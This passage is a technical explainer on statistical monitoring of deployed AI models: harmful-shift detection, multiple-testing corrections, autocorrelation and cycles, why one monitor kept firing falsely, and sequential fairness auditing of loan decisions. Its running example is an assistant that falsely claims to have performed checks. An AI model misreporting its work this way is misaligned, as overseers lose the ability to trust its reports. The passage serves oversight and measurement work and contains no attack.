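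When conditions keep changing, the test applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a rise after a long good period. Suppose the assistant's risk is 5% for 60 days and then jumps to 7%, and the tolerance is an increase of one point. The average since the start passes 6% only after another 60 days, so no valid test of that average can be expected to raise the alarm sooner. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation, much as an e-detector does. If each test has an error rate of δ, the average run length is then at least 1/δ observations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and shows that its method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in loss is larger.

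All these tests require labels showing which answers were wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace those labels with predictions from a second model, which estimates the first model's error from the input alone. The second model can estimate the error poorly and still rank most of the hard cases above most of the easy ones. The method therefore uses labelled data to set a cutoff on the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the inputs above it are actually easy, and then monitors the share of inputs above the cutoff.

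They tested the cutoff method on US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's 2014 data and then applied to data from other states and later years. The cutoff method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its detections were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its detections were false. On artificial shifts in four other datasets, the cutoff method detected 83%, with 11% of its detections false, while averaging detected 67%, with 41% false.

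The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of easy inputs the second model misclassifies as hard does not grow after deployment. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that assumptions of this kind are difficult to check. A monitor that uses only inputs also cannot detect an update that makes the assistant invent more checks on exactly the same prompts. Solozobov found the same limit with about 590,000 payment transactions. Indicators that needed no labels caught every simulated change in the inputs, but they missed changes in which kinds of transaction were fraudulent when the inputs looked the same.

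Zhang and colleagues compromise by combining a few correct labels with many automatic ones. Their basic estimate of the risk is

average automatic score on the unlabelled replies + (average true score − average automatic score) on the labelled replies

Suppose a judge flags 8.0% of the assistant's unchecked replies. On a random sample checked by people, the judge flags 7.8% and the people flag 6.9%. The estimate is 8.0 + 6.9 − 7.8, or 7.1%. It is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the sample measures the judge's average error. But a bad judge makes the estimate noisier, so the method can adjust the judge's weight using only past data. The resulting confidence sequence replaces the one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

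### Many metrics at once

Operators usually track more than one behaviour, so false alarms add up. One hundred monitors that each raise one false alarm a year produce 100 in total, or about one every four days. Overlap between the metrics doesn't change this total, but it tends to make the alarms arrive in clusters, whereas alarms from independent metrics are scattered.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error equally among the tests. It works however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For 100 monitors to give one false alarm a year in total, each must have a run length of 100 years. By the delay formula, this adds (ln 100)/D to every delay, which is 2.4 days for a rise to 7% and 9.3 days for a rise to 6%.

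The shares don't have to be equal. The operator could give half the budget to the rate of invented checks, for a run length of two years. The other 99 metrics would split the remaining half, and each would need a run length of 198 years. This adds less than half a day of delay for the important metric at 7%. The operator has to fix the shares before seeing the scores.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than necessary if somebody only looks at transcripts after an alarm. The operator can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. With K metrics and a target rate of α, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rα/K, and raises an alarm for the r metrics with the smallest p-values.

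Suppose a weekly review of 100 metrics finds ten p-values below 0.005, two of them below 0.0005, and the rest above 0.05. With α = 5%, Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.05/100 = 0.0005 and flags two metrics. Benjamini–Hochberg uses a threshold of 10 × 0.05/100 = 0.005 for the tenth-smallest p-value and flags all ten. If no metric has changed, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising any alarm, and Benjamini–Hochberg still keeps that chance at 5%.

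The usual proof requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and an operator seldom knows whether overlapping metrics meet that condition. The e-value version, *e-BH*, does not need it. For K metrics and a limit of α, it finds the largest r for which the r-th largest e-value is at least K/(αr), and flags the r metrics with the largest e-values. With 100 metrics and a 5% limit, a single alarm needs an e-value of at least 2,000, but ten alarms together need only 200 each. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof. Each false alarm adds 1/r to the share of alarms that are false, and its e-value e is at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most αe/K. The expected value of e is at most 1 for an unchanged metric, so each unchanged metric adds at most α/K to the expected share. There are at most K unchanged metrics, so the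 expected share is at most α, however the metrics depend on one another.

This generality reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has a false discovery rate far below its target, so it misses changes it could have reported. The paper proposes a correction.

### Tests that keep arriving

An operator who reviews results weekly can sort them all before deciding, but one who tests each update on release must decide without knowing how many tests will follow. Online methods handle this by treating the permitted error as a budget. In *alpha-investing*, each test uses some of the budget and each discovery adds some back.

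According to *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024), such methods began with p-values, and Xu and Ramdas extended them to dependent e-values. In their simplest rule, the operator gives test k a share w_k of the budget, with the shares adding up to at most 1. The test raises an alarm if its e-value reaches 1/[αw_k(R + 1)], where R is the number of earlier alarms. With shares of 1/[k(k + 1)] and α = 5%, the tenth update needs an e-value of 2,200 with no earlier alarms and 550 with three. Later work, including *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) and *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026), aims to get more power from the same budget.

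Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that under continuous monitoring, any set of monitors with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if the system never changes, a monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and an operator who waits for that first alarm and reports it will report only false alarms, however long the wait.

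They propose limiting the *error over patience* instead, which is the false discovery rate at the moment of reporting divided by the expected monitoring time up to then. Their procedure applies the e-BH thresholds to one e-detector per metric. For the assistant with 100 metrics and a limit of 1/365 per day, a single alarm requires an e-detector value of at least 36,500, and ten alarms together require at least 3,650 each. If nothing changes, the average run length is at least a year. An operator who reports within 30 days has a false discovery rate of at most 30/365, or about 8%, even if the scores influence the choice of day. The metrics may be correlated, but each e-detector must remain valid when the operator can see all the other metrics.

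In one simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas monitored 100 independent streams for 400 steps. Either 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The table shows how long three methods took to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of any alarm if nothing changes | Delay with 10 changed | Delay with 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, uncorrected for the number of streams | 97% | 61 steps | 68 steps |
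| Bonferroni thresholds | 3% | 104 steps | 112 steps |
| e-BH thresholds | 3% | 85 steps | 77 steps |

The e-BH thresholds fall as more streams show evidence, so the method identifies the affected streams sooner when a change is widespread. Its advantage over Bonferroni shrinks when few streams change and almost disappears when only one does. Bonferroni also gives a stronger guarantee, since it limits the expected number of false alarms and not just their share of all alarms.

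### Pooling or splitting

The operator must also decide whether to monitor all replies together or split them into groups, for example by topic. Monitoring them together detects a system-wide change faster but dilutes a change that affects only one group. Splitting them keeps that change visible, but each group has less data and gets only a share of the total allowed false-alarm rate.

Suppose the assistant's 500 daily replies fall evenly into ten topics, and the operator accepts one false alarm a year in total. A pooled monitor can have a run length of one year, while each topic monitor needs one of ten years. The delay formula gives the following results for monitors tuned to the change being detected.

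| Change | Pooled monitor | A changed topic's own monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All topics rise from 5% to 7% | 6 days | 64 days |
| One topic rises from 5% to 25% | 6 days | 1 day |
| One topic rises from 5% to 7% | 580 days | 64 days |

In the first row, the earliest of the ten topic alarms would come sooner than 64 days, but probably still well after the pooled alarm. In the last row, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%, so the pooled monitor is almost useless.

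An operator with this much data has little reason to choose between pooled and topic monitors, because running both adds little delay. The delay depends on the error budget only through its logarithm. If the pooled monitor takes half the budget and the topic monitors share the rest, every run length doubles. This adds less than half a day to the pooled delay in the first row and about four days to the topic delay in the last row.

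Other methods combine the streams more finely. Halme and Koivunen describe SUM-CUSUM, which runs a CUSUM on each stream, adds the totals, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. It works even if the streams change at different times, but every unchanged stream adds noise to the sum. A method by Xie and Siegmund assumes only a small fraction of streams will change, so it gives less weight to streams with weak evidence of a change.

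Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 streams. They kept the total strength of the change constant but spread it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. Methods designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when only one stream changed, but lost their advantage as the change spread. A method that shrinks all its estimates of the new averages towards zero did best with widespread changes. The operator's expectation of how widely a failure would spread is therefore worth building into the monitor.

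It matters more as the number of metrics grows. When the new average of every stream is unknown, the theoretical minimum for the worst-case delay times D is no longer just ln γ but approximately

ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ

for K streams. With γ = 182,500, the first term is 12. The second is 1.2 for one stream and 125 for 100 streams, so a monitor prepared for any combination of changes in 100 metrics could spend most of its delay working out what has changed. The formula is exact only for very long run lengths, but it is a good reason to keep the list of metrics short or to specify in advance which changes matter.

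Pooled methods save time because they do not need to identify which metrics have changed. In further simulations with 50 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled methods usually raised the alarm sooner than methods that identify the changed streams, especially when many had changed. Methods of the second kind need sufficient evidence from each stream they identify, however strong the evidence from the others. An operator can therefore act on the pooled alarm, for instance by pausing an update, and wait for the separate monitors to show which behaviours to investigate.

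## What happens when successive outputs are correlated?

The false-alarm rates and delays calculated so far mostly assume that each reply, or each day's count, is independent of the one before. Live traffic often violates this assumption, which usually causes more false alarms than the operator planned for.

Replies in one conversation share a context, so an assistant that falsely claims to have checked something may refer back to that claim and make another false one. A memory feature can carry the same error into later conversations. Users also adapt to the answers they get. Xie adds that tools create feedback loops and that the sources a model searches change over time.

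Server routing can also make successive replies correlated. In August 2025 a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the routing was "sticky", so after a request reached a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. In the worst hour the bug affected 16% of requests, but some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

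The mix of prompts also varies with the time of day and the day of the week. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work and careers was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night.

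The correlation between successive measurements depends partly on how often they are taken. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that measurements are correlated when the time between them is shorter than the time a disturbance takes to fade. For example, a server fault that lasts an hour affects one or two daily counts, but about 60 counts taken every minute.

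### How much information is left?

The *autocorrelation* at lag k is the correlation between a score and the score k steps later:

ρₖ = E[(xₜ − μ)(xₜ₊ₖ − μ)] / σ²

In the simplest model, called a first-order autoregressive process, each day keeps a fraction f of the previous day's deviation from the average and adds fresh noise:

xₜ − μ = f(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + noise

After two days f² of the deviation is left, and after k days fᵏ, so ρₖ = fᵏ.

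The variance of an average of n scores follows as it did for clustered paraphrases, except that the correlation now fades with distance. There are n − k pairs of scores at lag k, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the sum. The variance of the average is therefore

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

For a long record, k/n is close to zero at all the lags where ρₖ matters. The sum is then f + f² + f³ + …, which equals f/(1 − f), and the bracket becomes (1 + f)/(1 − f). Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size:

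n(1 − f)/(1 + f)

With f = 0.5, the effective sample size is a third of n. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an approximation for correlation that fades slowly. If the correlation falls by a factor of e every τ steps, the effective sample size is about n/(2τ). The table applies the exact formula to the assistant's 60-day baseline and to a test that ignores the correlation and has a nominal error rate of 5%.

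| Correlation between neighbouring days | Share of the data left | 60 days are worth | True error rate of a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 49 days | 8% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 32 days | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20 days | 26% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 7 days | 51% |

Correlation does the least harm to a chart that tests each day separately, because it clusters the high days without making them more common. It does more harm to methods that combine evidence from several days. Suppose the operator charts weekly averages and sets the upper limit at three standard deviations, calculated as if the days were independent. An unchanged system would cross that limit about once in 14 years if the days were independent, but about once in 37 weeks with f = 0.5. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports an extreme case in which a detector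 that ignored autocorrelation always raised an alarm.

### How to detect dependence

An *autocorrelation plot*, or correlogram, shows the estimated ρₖ at each lag. If the scores are independent, about 95% of the estimates fall within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.25 for 60 days. On a plot of 20 lags, about one estimate will therefore fall outside this band by chance. A slow decline from lag 1 suggests an autoregressive process, and a spike at lag 7 suggests a weekly cycle.

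The *Ljung–Box test* combines the first h lags into one statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρ̂ₖ²/(n − k)

For independent scores, Q averages about h, and with ten lags the test rejects independence at the 5% level when Q exceeds 18.3. The test often misses correlation in short records. With 60 days of data and f = 0.3, it would probably not reject independence, even though that much correlation removes nearly half of the information.

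Han and Qu (2026) found, in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, that the test can also go wrong on long records of forecasting errors. It rejects too often when the size of the noise varies over time, even if the scores are uncorrelated. On one weather dataset it had the opposite fault, because one enormous error dominated the variance and pushed all the estimated autocorrelations towards zero. Q came out between 0.05 and 0.64, where independent scores would average 10, and the p-value was close to 1, which a careless reader would take as good evidence of independence.

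### Does a model perform worse at certain hours?

*Fourier analysis* finds cycles by writing a series of measurements as a sum of waves and measuring how much of the variance each frequency accounts for. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, applied it to a fixed version of GPT-4o. Every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, they asked the model the same multiple-choice physics question ten times. They scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each batch of ten.

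The overall average was 0.63, with no significant trend. Six frequencies exceeded a 95% threshold based on 1,000 random shuffles of the record. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the batch averages and moved the score over a range of 0.14.

None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that varies over the week. Multiplying a wave of one cycle a day by a wave of one cycle a week produces waves of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles a day, which have periods of 21 and 28 hours. The measured peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

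The published figures are also roughly what noise alone would produce. The analysis covered about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing its threshold by luck, so a record without any rhythm would have four or five peaks on average. If the frequencies were independent, it would have six or more over a quarter of the time. Each reported peak accounted for about 3.4% of the variance, so four or five chance peaks of that size would seem to explain about 15%. Noise also accounts for nearly all the variance in the record. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.0068 even if the model never changed. The published spectrum implies a total variance of 0.0069.

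*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect of time in 50,173 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of additional variance in whether an answer was correct, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. The rhythm reported for GPT-4o would explain about 2% on a similar scale. The analysis treated hour and day of the week separately, so it could partly miss a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends.

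Server load seems to follow a weekly cycle. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran one task on GPT-4.1 over five days, and the model responded faster at the weekend while its average performance stayed fairly stable. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That statement rules out a deliberate policy of lowering quality, but not small numerical effects from changing batch sizes. On present evidence, an operator has more reason to expect cycles from the mix of prompts than from the model.

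### How a cycle can pass for drift

Suppose the assistant's rate of invented checks varies smoothly between 4% in the early morning and 6% in mid-afternoon, when people bring it harder tasks, and averages 5% over the day. If the operator took the baseline from all hours but later scores only afternoon replies, the rate will seem to have risen by almost a percentage point.

Poor timing can make a daily cycle look like a gradual trend. Suppose a scoring job samples the replies from the hour in which it starts, takes 25 hours, and then starts again. Each run begins one hour later in the day than the last, so the job takes 24 runs, or 25 days, to cover the whole daily cycle. The measured rate can climb from 4% to 6% over twelve and a half days even though the rate follows the same cycle every day. Engineers call this *aliasing*, and Tschisgale and Wulff list it among the risks of measuring only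 every three hours.

Weekly cycles cause a similar problem. A rate of 5.5% on weekdays and 3.75% at weekends also averages 5% over the week. If an operator tests every Friday evening whether that week's 2,500 weekday replies fit a rate of 5%, about one test in five will show a significant rise.

The simplest protection is to compare whole weeks with whole weeks, or each hour with the same hour in the baseline. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend evenly spaced measurements over one or more full weeks.

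### How to allow for correlation

Averaging over longer periods removes much of the correlation as well as the weekly cycle. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, neighbouring weekly averages are correlated at only 0.12. But a sudden failure on Monday may go unnoticed until Sunday.

An operator who wants to keep the daily scores can correct the standard error instead. The *Newey–West* method replaces σ² with an estimate of the *long-run variance*:

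γ₀ + 2 Σ [1 − k/(L + 1)] γₖ

Here γₖ is the estimated covariance between scores k steps apart, and the sum stops at lag L. Tschisgale and Wulff used a lag of seven days when they tested for a trend, so that a weekly cycle would not make the trend look more certain than it was. The correction is incomplete if L is too small. For daily scores with f = 0.5, the true long-run variance is 3σ², but the formula with L = 7 gives about 2.5σ² even if every covariance is estimated without error.

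*Block resampling* also allows for correlation, but without a formula. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that shuffling single observations destroys the serial correlation that an unchanged system may have. The shuffled records vary too little from one stretch to another, so ordinary swings in the real record look significant. Resampling blocks of consecutive days keeps most of the correlation. Each block must be longer than the correlation lasts, but there must also be enough blocks, and a 60-day baseline contains only eight separate week-long blocks.

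A third approach is to model the correlation and monitor the forecast errors. The operator forecasts each day's count from the previous day's and charts the *residual*, the actual count minus the forecast. If the model is right, the residuals of an unchanged system are independent, so the usual limits apply. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) show in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that this reduces the problem exactly to the independent case for a first-order process with a known, constant f and normally distributed noise.

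Residual charts restore the false-alarm rate but not the lost information. Suppose the average count jumps by δ. The first forecast knows nothing of the jump, so the first residual rises by the full δ. From the next day on, the forecast includes f times the jump, and the residuals rise by only (1 − f)δ. Their standard deviation is σ√(1 − f²), so the evidence each day provides, which depends on the squared ratio of shift to noise, falls by a factor of

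(1 − f)²/(1 − f²) = (1 − f)/(1 + f)

This is the same factor as in the effective sample size. With f = 0.5 and an unchanged daily standard deviation, the assistant's CUSUM would take about seven days instead of three to detect a rise to 7%. Larsen and colleagues use the full first residual by testing every possible starting date in a moving window. In simulations, their method performed about as well as a CUSUM on the residuals and was more likely to identify the correct date. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) notes that the best tests for autoregressive data can be slow to compute on long streams and looks for faster ones.

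### When correlation does not matter

The bet against a rate of at most 5% needs none of these corrections, as long as the probability that the next reply is flagged, given the earlier replies, never exceeds 5%. That condition does not guarantee that a z-test, a CUSUM limit calculated for independent scores or a conformal test martingale is valid when replies are correlated.

A weekly cycle can break that condition. If the rate is 5.5% on weekdays and 3.75% at weekends, the bet is in the operator's favour five days a week. The operator could raise the ceiling to 6%, but that slows detection as much as a tolerance of one point. It is cheaper to let the ceiling follow the cycle, which changes the multiplier for each reply from 1 + λ(X − 0.05) to

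1 + λ(X − mₜ)

Here mₜ is the highest normal rate for that hour and weekday, and the operator must fix it before seeing the reply. The same proof works if every mₜ is an upper bound. In practice the operator has to estimate these bounds from the baseline, so the bounds need a margin for error.

### A monitor that never stopped firing

Han and Qu tested what happens when a monitor's assumption fails in a working system. They ran three pretrained time-series forecasting models on five datasets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. A Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after each new error, learned to correct the forecasts. A conformal test martingale compared the size of the filter's latest error, relative to its expected size, with the previous 250 errors. It raised an alarm when its value reached 20, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. After an alarm, the filter discarded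 part of what it had learned and adapted faster for the next 50 steps.

Each combination of dataset and forecasting model ran with three random seeds and three versions of the set-up, making 135 runs. Every run raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each. At a 5% error rate, only about seven runs should have raised any. The runs are not independent, though, because they reuse 15 forecast streams. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change.

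The control experiments are therefore more informative. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor artificial exchangeable scores, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the code was sound. They then sent artificial data through the whole system. These data followed a smooth, fixed pattern with independent noise and no drift, yet the monitor fired in all 60 runs, 33 to 42 times in each.

The scores were dependent for at least two reasons. Each forecast covered 96 steps, and the next covered 95 of the same ones, so a single odd measurement could affect 96 scores in a row. The filter also learned from each error, so every score depended on the corrections made after earlier ones. Han and Qu did not determine how much each reason contributed. The response to alarms cannot have been the only cause, because a version with that response switched off also raised an alarm in all 45 runs.

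Responding to the monitor's alarms made the damage worse. On the weather data, the errors grew for a while before one extreme event. The monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps during that period, so the filter never had the 50 steps without an alarm that it needed to settle. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the event was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the filter broke down completely in all six runs. Discarding what the filter had learned was enough to cause the breakdown, but faster adaptation alone never caused it.

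Han and Qu also replayed the recorded p-values through e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when it should have raised between one and five. An e-detector combines bets that are supposed to be fair while nothing changes. Dependence made these bets profitable, and the compounding winnings would soon pass any threshold, so neither a different rule for combining the bets nor a higher threshold could help.

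### Testing the monitor on unchanged data

Han and Qu conclude that anyone who reports an anytime-valid guarantee should also report how often the monitor raises an alarm on clean data, and should test the deployed version on data without a change for as long as it will run in practice. For the assistant, the operator can first feed the monitor shuffled baseline scores to check the code and the threshold. The operator can then run a frozen copy of the assistant through the complete system, with its real traffic, judge and schedule, to check whether the assumptions hold. If the company changes the assistant's instructions after every alarm, a further test has to include those changes, because they affect later scores.

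Such tests need many runs. Sixty runs without an alarm are just enough to exclude a false-alarm rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and a single alarm raises that bound to about 8%. For a monitor designed to give one false alarm a year, sixty year-long runs would require sixty years of unchanged behaviour, which is impractical. The operator can instead join randomly chosen weeks from the baseline into a thousand artificial years and raise the CUSUM limit until these years average one alarm each. The limit may still be too low, because eight baseline weeks contain no school holidays or slow seasonal shifts.

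Keeping the frozen copy running alongside the live assistant, on a sample of the same prompts, covers those cases as they arise. If both monitors raise an alarm in the same week, the prompts or the judge are more likely causes than the latest update. Running the copy takes extra computing, and it is possible only if the operator controls the model or the supplier keeps the old version unchanged.

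## How can unequal treatment of groups be monitored as decisions arrive?

A system's overall approval rate can stay almost constant while its treatment of one group gets much worse. Suppose a lender's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and approves 60% from each group. If an update lowers the approval rate for group B to 50%, the overall rate falls only from 60% to 59%. To detect the change quickly, the lender has to monitor the difference between the groups.

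*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates, so its measure is the difference

P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

P(approved | group A, would repay) − P(approved | group B, would repay)

The two measures can give different results. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan, and the system approves exactly those people, the equal opportunity gap is zero but the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points.

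### What a yearly audit misses

If the lender audits the system every January and the harmful update comes on 1 February, group B loses ten approvals a day, or more than 3,000 by the next audit. An audit of the whole year's decisions could also miss a temporary fault, because a ten-point gap that lasts one month adds less than one point to the year's average gap.

Much of the available software is designed for such one-off audits. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), two open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, give only a snapshot of a model's fairness. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recomputes its measures on scheduled windows of live data and sends an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. A small gap may never trigger an alert, so the paper proposes a CUSUM (cumulative sum) that adds up small excesses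 across windows.

### A monitor step by step

Checking after every decision can raise false alarms, because early gaps between groups are often due to chance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a firm that has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from the first and two from the second, a gap of 33 percentage points. If every candidate had the same 50% chance of being hired, a gap at least that large would appear 69% of the time. A monitor therefore needs to be able to return "undecided" as well as "fair" or "unfair".

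The method in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) can supply all three. It treats the lender's record as a *Markov chain*, a sequence of events in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. An applicant from group A or B arrives, the system approves or rejects the application, and the next applicant arrives. Demographic parity is then the difference between the two groups' approval probabilities, which are fixed but unknown.

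The monitor pairs the first decision on group A with the first on group B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair scores 1 if only the applicant from group A got the loan, −1 if only the applicant from group B did, and 0 otherwise. The average score after n pairs estimates the gap, and the interval around it is

average ± √[4.26 × (2 ln(1.28 ln 4n) + ln(2/δ)) / n]

These intervals form a confidence sequence with error rate δ. Suppose the lender sets δ at 5% and the tolerance at five points. The verdict is "fair" if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, "unfair" if the whole interval lies outside that range, and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows the result if the monitor starts on the day of the update and the average stays at exactly ten points.

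| Day | Pairs | Interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | −8.9 to 28.9 | Undecided |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.4 to 18.6 | Undecided |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.8 to 16.2 | Undecided |
| 160 | 16,000 | 5.1 to 14.9 | Unfair |

The verdict changes on about day 153, after 15,300 pairs. Group B's 100 decisions a day limit the pace, because each pair needs one of them. With 500 applicants a day from each group, the same verdict would take 31 days.

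Pairing leaves 800 decisions on group A unused every day. Using them would reduce the variance of the estimated gap by only 44%, and 90% of the remaining variance would come from group B. It would help more to narrow the interval above, which is wide partly because it allows for the largest possible variance. The confidence sequence described earlier, with an estimated standard deviation and tuned to the right sample size, would need only about 1,800 pairs, or 18 days, though its guarantee would then be approximate.

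A monitor takes much longer to reach a verdict when the gap is close to the tolerance. The monitor in the table would take about 11 years to decide on a true gap of six points. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an outside auditor who can send a system only a limited number of test cases. The auditor's test compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit one below it, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Here too, when a model was near the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of test cases before reaching a verdict. Audits of equal opportunity needed more data than audits of demographic parity, because equal opportunity counts only the truly qualified cases.

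### Past outcomes and present probabilities

The calculation so far assumes that the approval rates are fixed. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, drop this assumption and model each decision as the toss of a coin whose probability of heads may change between tosses. They distinguish the share of heads so far, the average probability of heads so far and the probability of heads on the current toss. To assess group fairness, the monitor compares two such coins.

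Suppose a system approves loans for 60% of group A and 50% of group B for 100 days, then for 50% of group A and 60% of group B for another 100 days. Over the 200 days, the average gap is close to zero in both the outcomes and the probabilities, although the system currently disadvantages group A by ten points. A regulator can check whether past applicants from both groups were approved at equal rates by counting applications and approvals. But an applicant deciding whether to apply tomorrow needs the current probability, which a monitor can estimate only with an assumption about how the probabilities change.

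Predicting the long run also requires assumptions. A coin that has always come up tails may do so forever or switch to heads at some later toss. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner use this example to prove that no monitor can give a reliable interval for the long-run share of heads if the coin's behaviour can change in any way at all.

Changing rates also make the pairing in the example unreliable. On day 10, the monitor pairs a decision on group B with one on group A from day 2, because decisions on group A arrive nine times as often. If the lender tightened its rules for everybody on day 5, the pairs would show a false gap between the groups. Pairing each decision on group B with the latest one on group A avoids this.

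### When the monitor has only part of the record

An outside monitor may see each applicant's group and the lender's decision but not the credit score or other inputs. The visible record is no longer a Markov chain, since hidden conditions can link one decision to the next. For example, a system might favour group A for a long stretch and then group B for an equally long one. During the first stretch, a monitor that treated the decisions as independent would report a lasting bias with high confidence.

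*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) solves this with two main assumptions: the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, and the operator knows an upper limit on its *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until its starting state has little effect on its current state. The width of the interval grows with the square root of that limit.

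In practice this can make the guarantee useless. In the 2025 study, Henzinger and colleagues simulated a lender with 171 hidden states and used a cautious mixing-time limit of about 170,000 steps. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. Reducing the error for demographic parity to 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations, or about a million years for the lender in the example, which has a few thousand events a day. An auditor would do better to obtain the missing records than to rely on this interval.

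### When decisions change the people being judged

Loans affect borrowers' future credit scores, so equal treatment today can increase inequality later. If a lender approves more people from a disadvantaged group and many of them default, the group's average score falls.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, monitor the current gap between two groups' average credit scores while the lender's decisions keep changing it. The operator must know how much each event changes the average. In their example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so in a group of N people the average moves by 1/N. If xₛ is the score of the applicant at step s and Δₛ is the change that follows, the estimate of the current average is

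(1/t) Σ [xₛ − (Δ₁ + … + Δₛ₋₁)] + (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ₋₁)

The monitor estimates each group's current average score in two steps. It first removes the accumulated change from every observed score, which makes old and new scores comparable and gives an estimate of the starting average. It then adds back all the change to date. Finally, it subtracts one group's result from the other's.

In the simulations, a lender that enforced equal opportunity ended up with a larger gap in credit scores between groups than one that only maximised its own reward. A monitor that checked only equal opportunity would have rated the first lender as fair throughout. But the method depends on the assumed effect of each event. If a default actually lowers a score by two points instead of the assumed amount, or people's scores change for reasons unrelated to the lender, the estimate will become less accurate over time.

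### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test for unequal treatment with the betting method described earlier. For each pair of decisions, the auditor multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)

where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The alarm again comes when the money reaches 20. The bet λ starts at zero and adapts to past results, so the auditor does not have to guess in advance which group the system favours.

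The test's false-alarm guarantee requires only that, while the system is fair, the two groups have equal expected results at every step, given the past. It does not assume a Markov chain or fixed approval rates, and seasonal changes do not invalidate the guarantee if they affect both groups equally. However, the test gives less information than an interval because it can reject fairness but cannot confirm it.

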